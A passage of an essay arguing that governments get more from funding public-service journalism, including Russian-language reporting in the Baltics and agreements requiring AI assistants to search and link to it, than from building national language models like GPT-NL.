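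Assistants often overlook public reporting, and many broadcasters block them, so money for reporting needs to come with an agreement that lets assistants search it and requires AI companies to link to it and report how often their assistants use it. Such an agreement costs a government little. Broadcasters from several countries could negotiate it together, as the Dutch publishers did, because an AI company can more easily do without ERR than without every public broadcaster in Europe.

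GPT-NL's €13.5 million budget is also small by the standards of journalism. Commercial Dutch publishers spend €400 million a year on journalists' salaries alone, according to a representative quoted by the Dutch technology site IO+, so the whole budget would pay their journalists for about 12 days. Diverting the money to journalism would hardly change the supply of news in a country the size of the Netherlands. In Latvia, where public Russian-language radio has closed and the website is about to follow, a much smaller sum would determine whether any public newsroom still reports regularly in Russian.

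There are good reasons unrelated to news for building public models. Ticino can translate confidential papers without sending them abroad, researchers can study how training data shapes answers, and Romansh speakers get a model developed with their language in mind. But a government that wants Russian speakers to know about its pension decisions should first make sure that somebody reports them in Russian. A broadcaster that already does this can add NEO at modest cost and learn from the questions NEO cannot answer. A national model would be the most expensive way to reach those listeners, and it would still need reporting in Russian.
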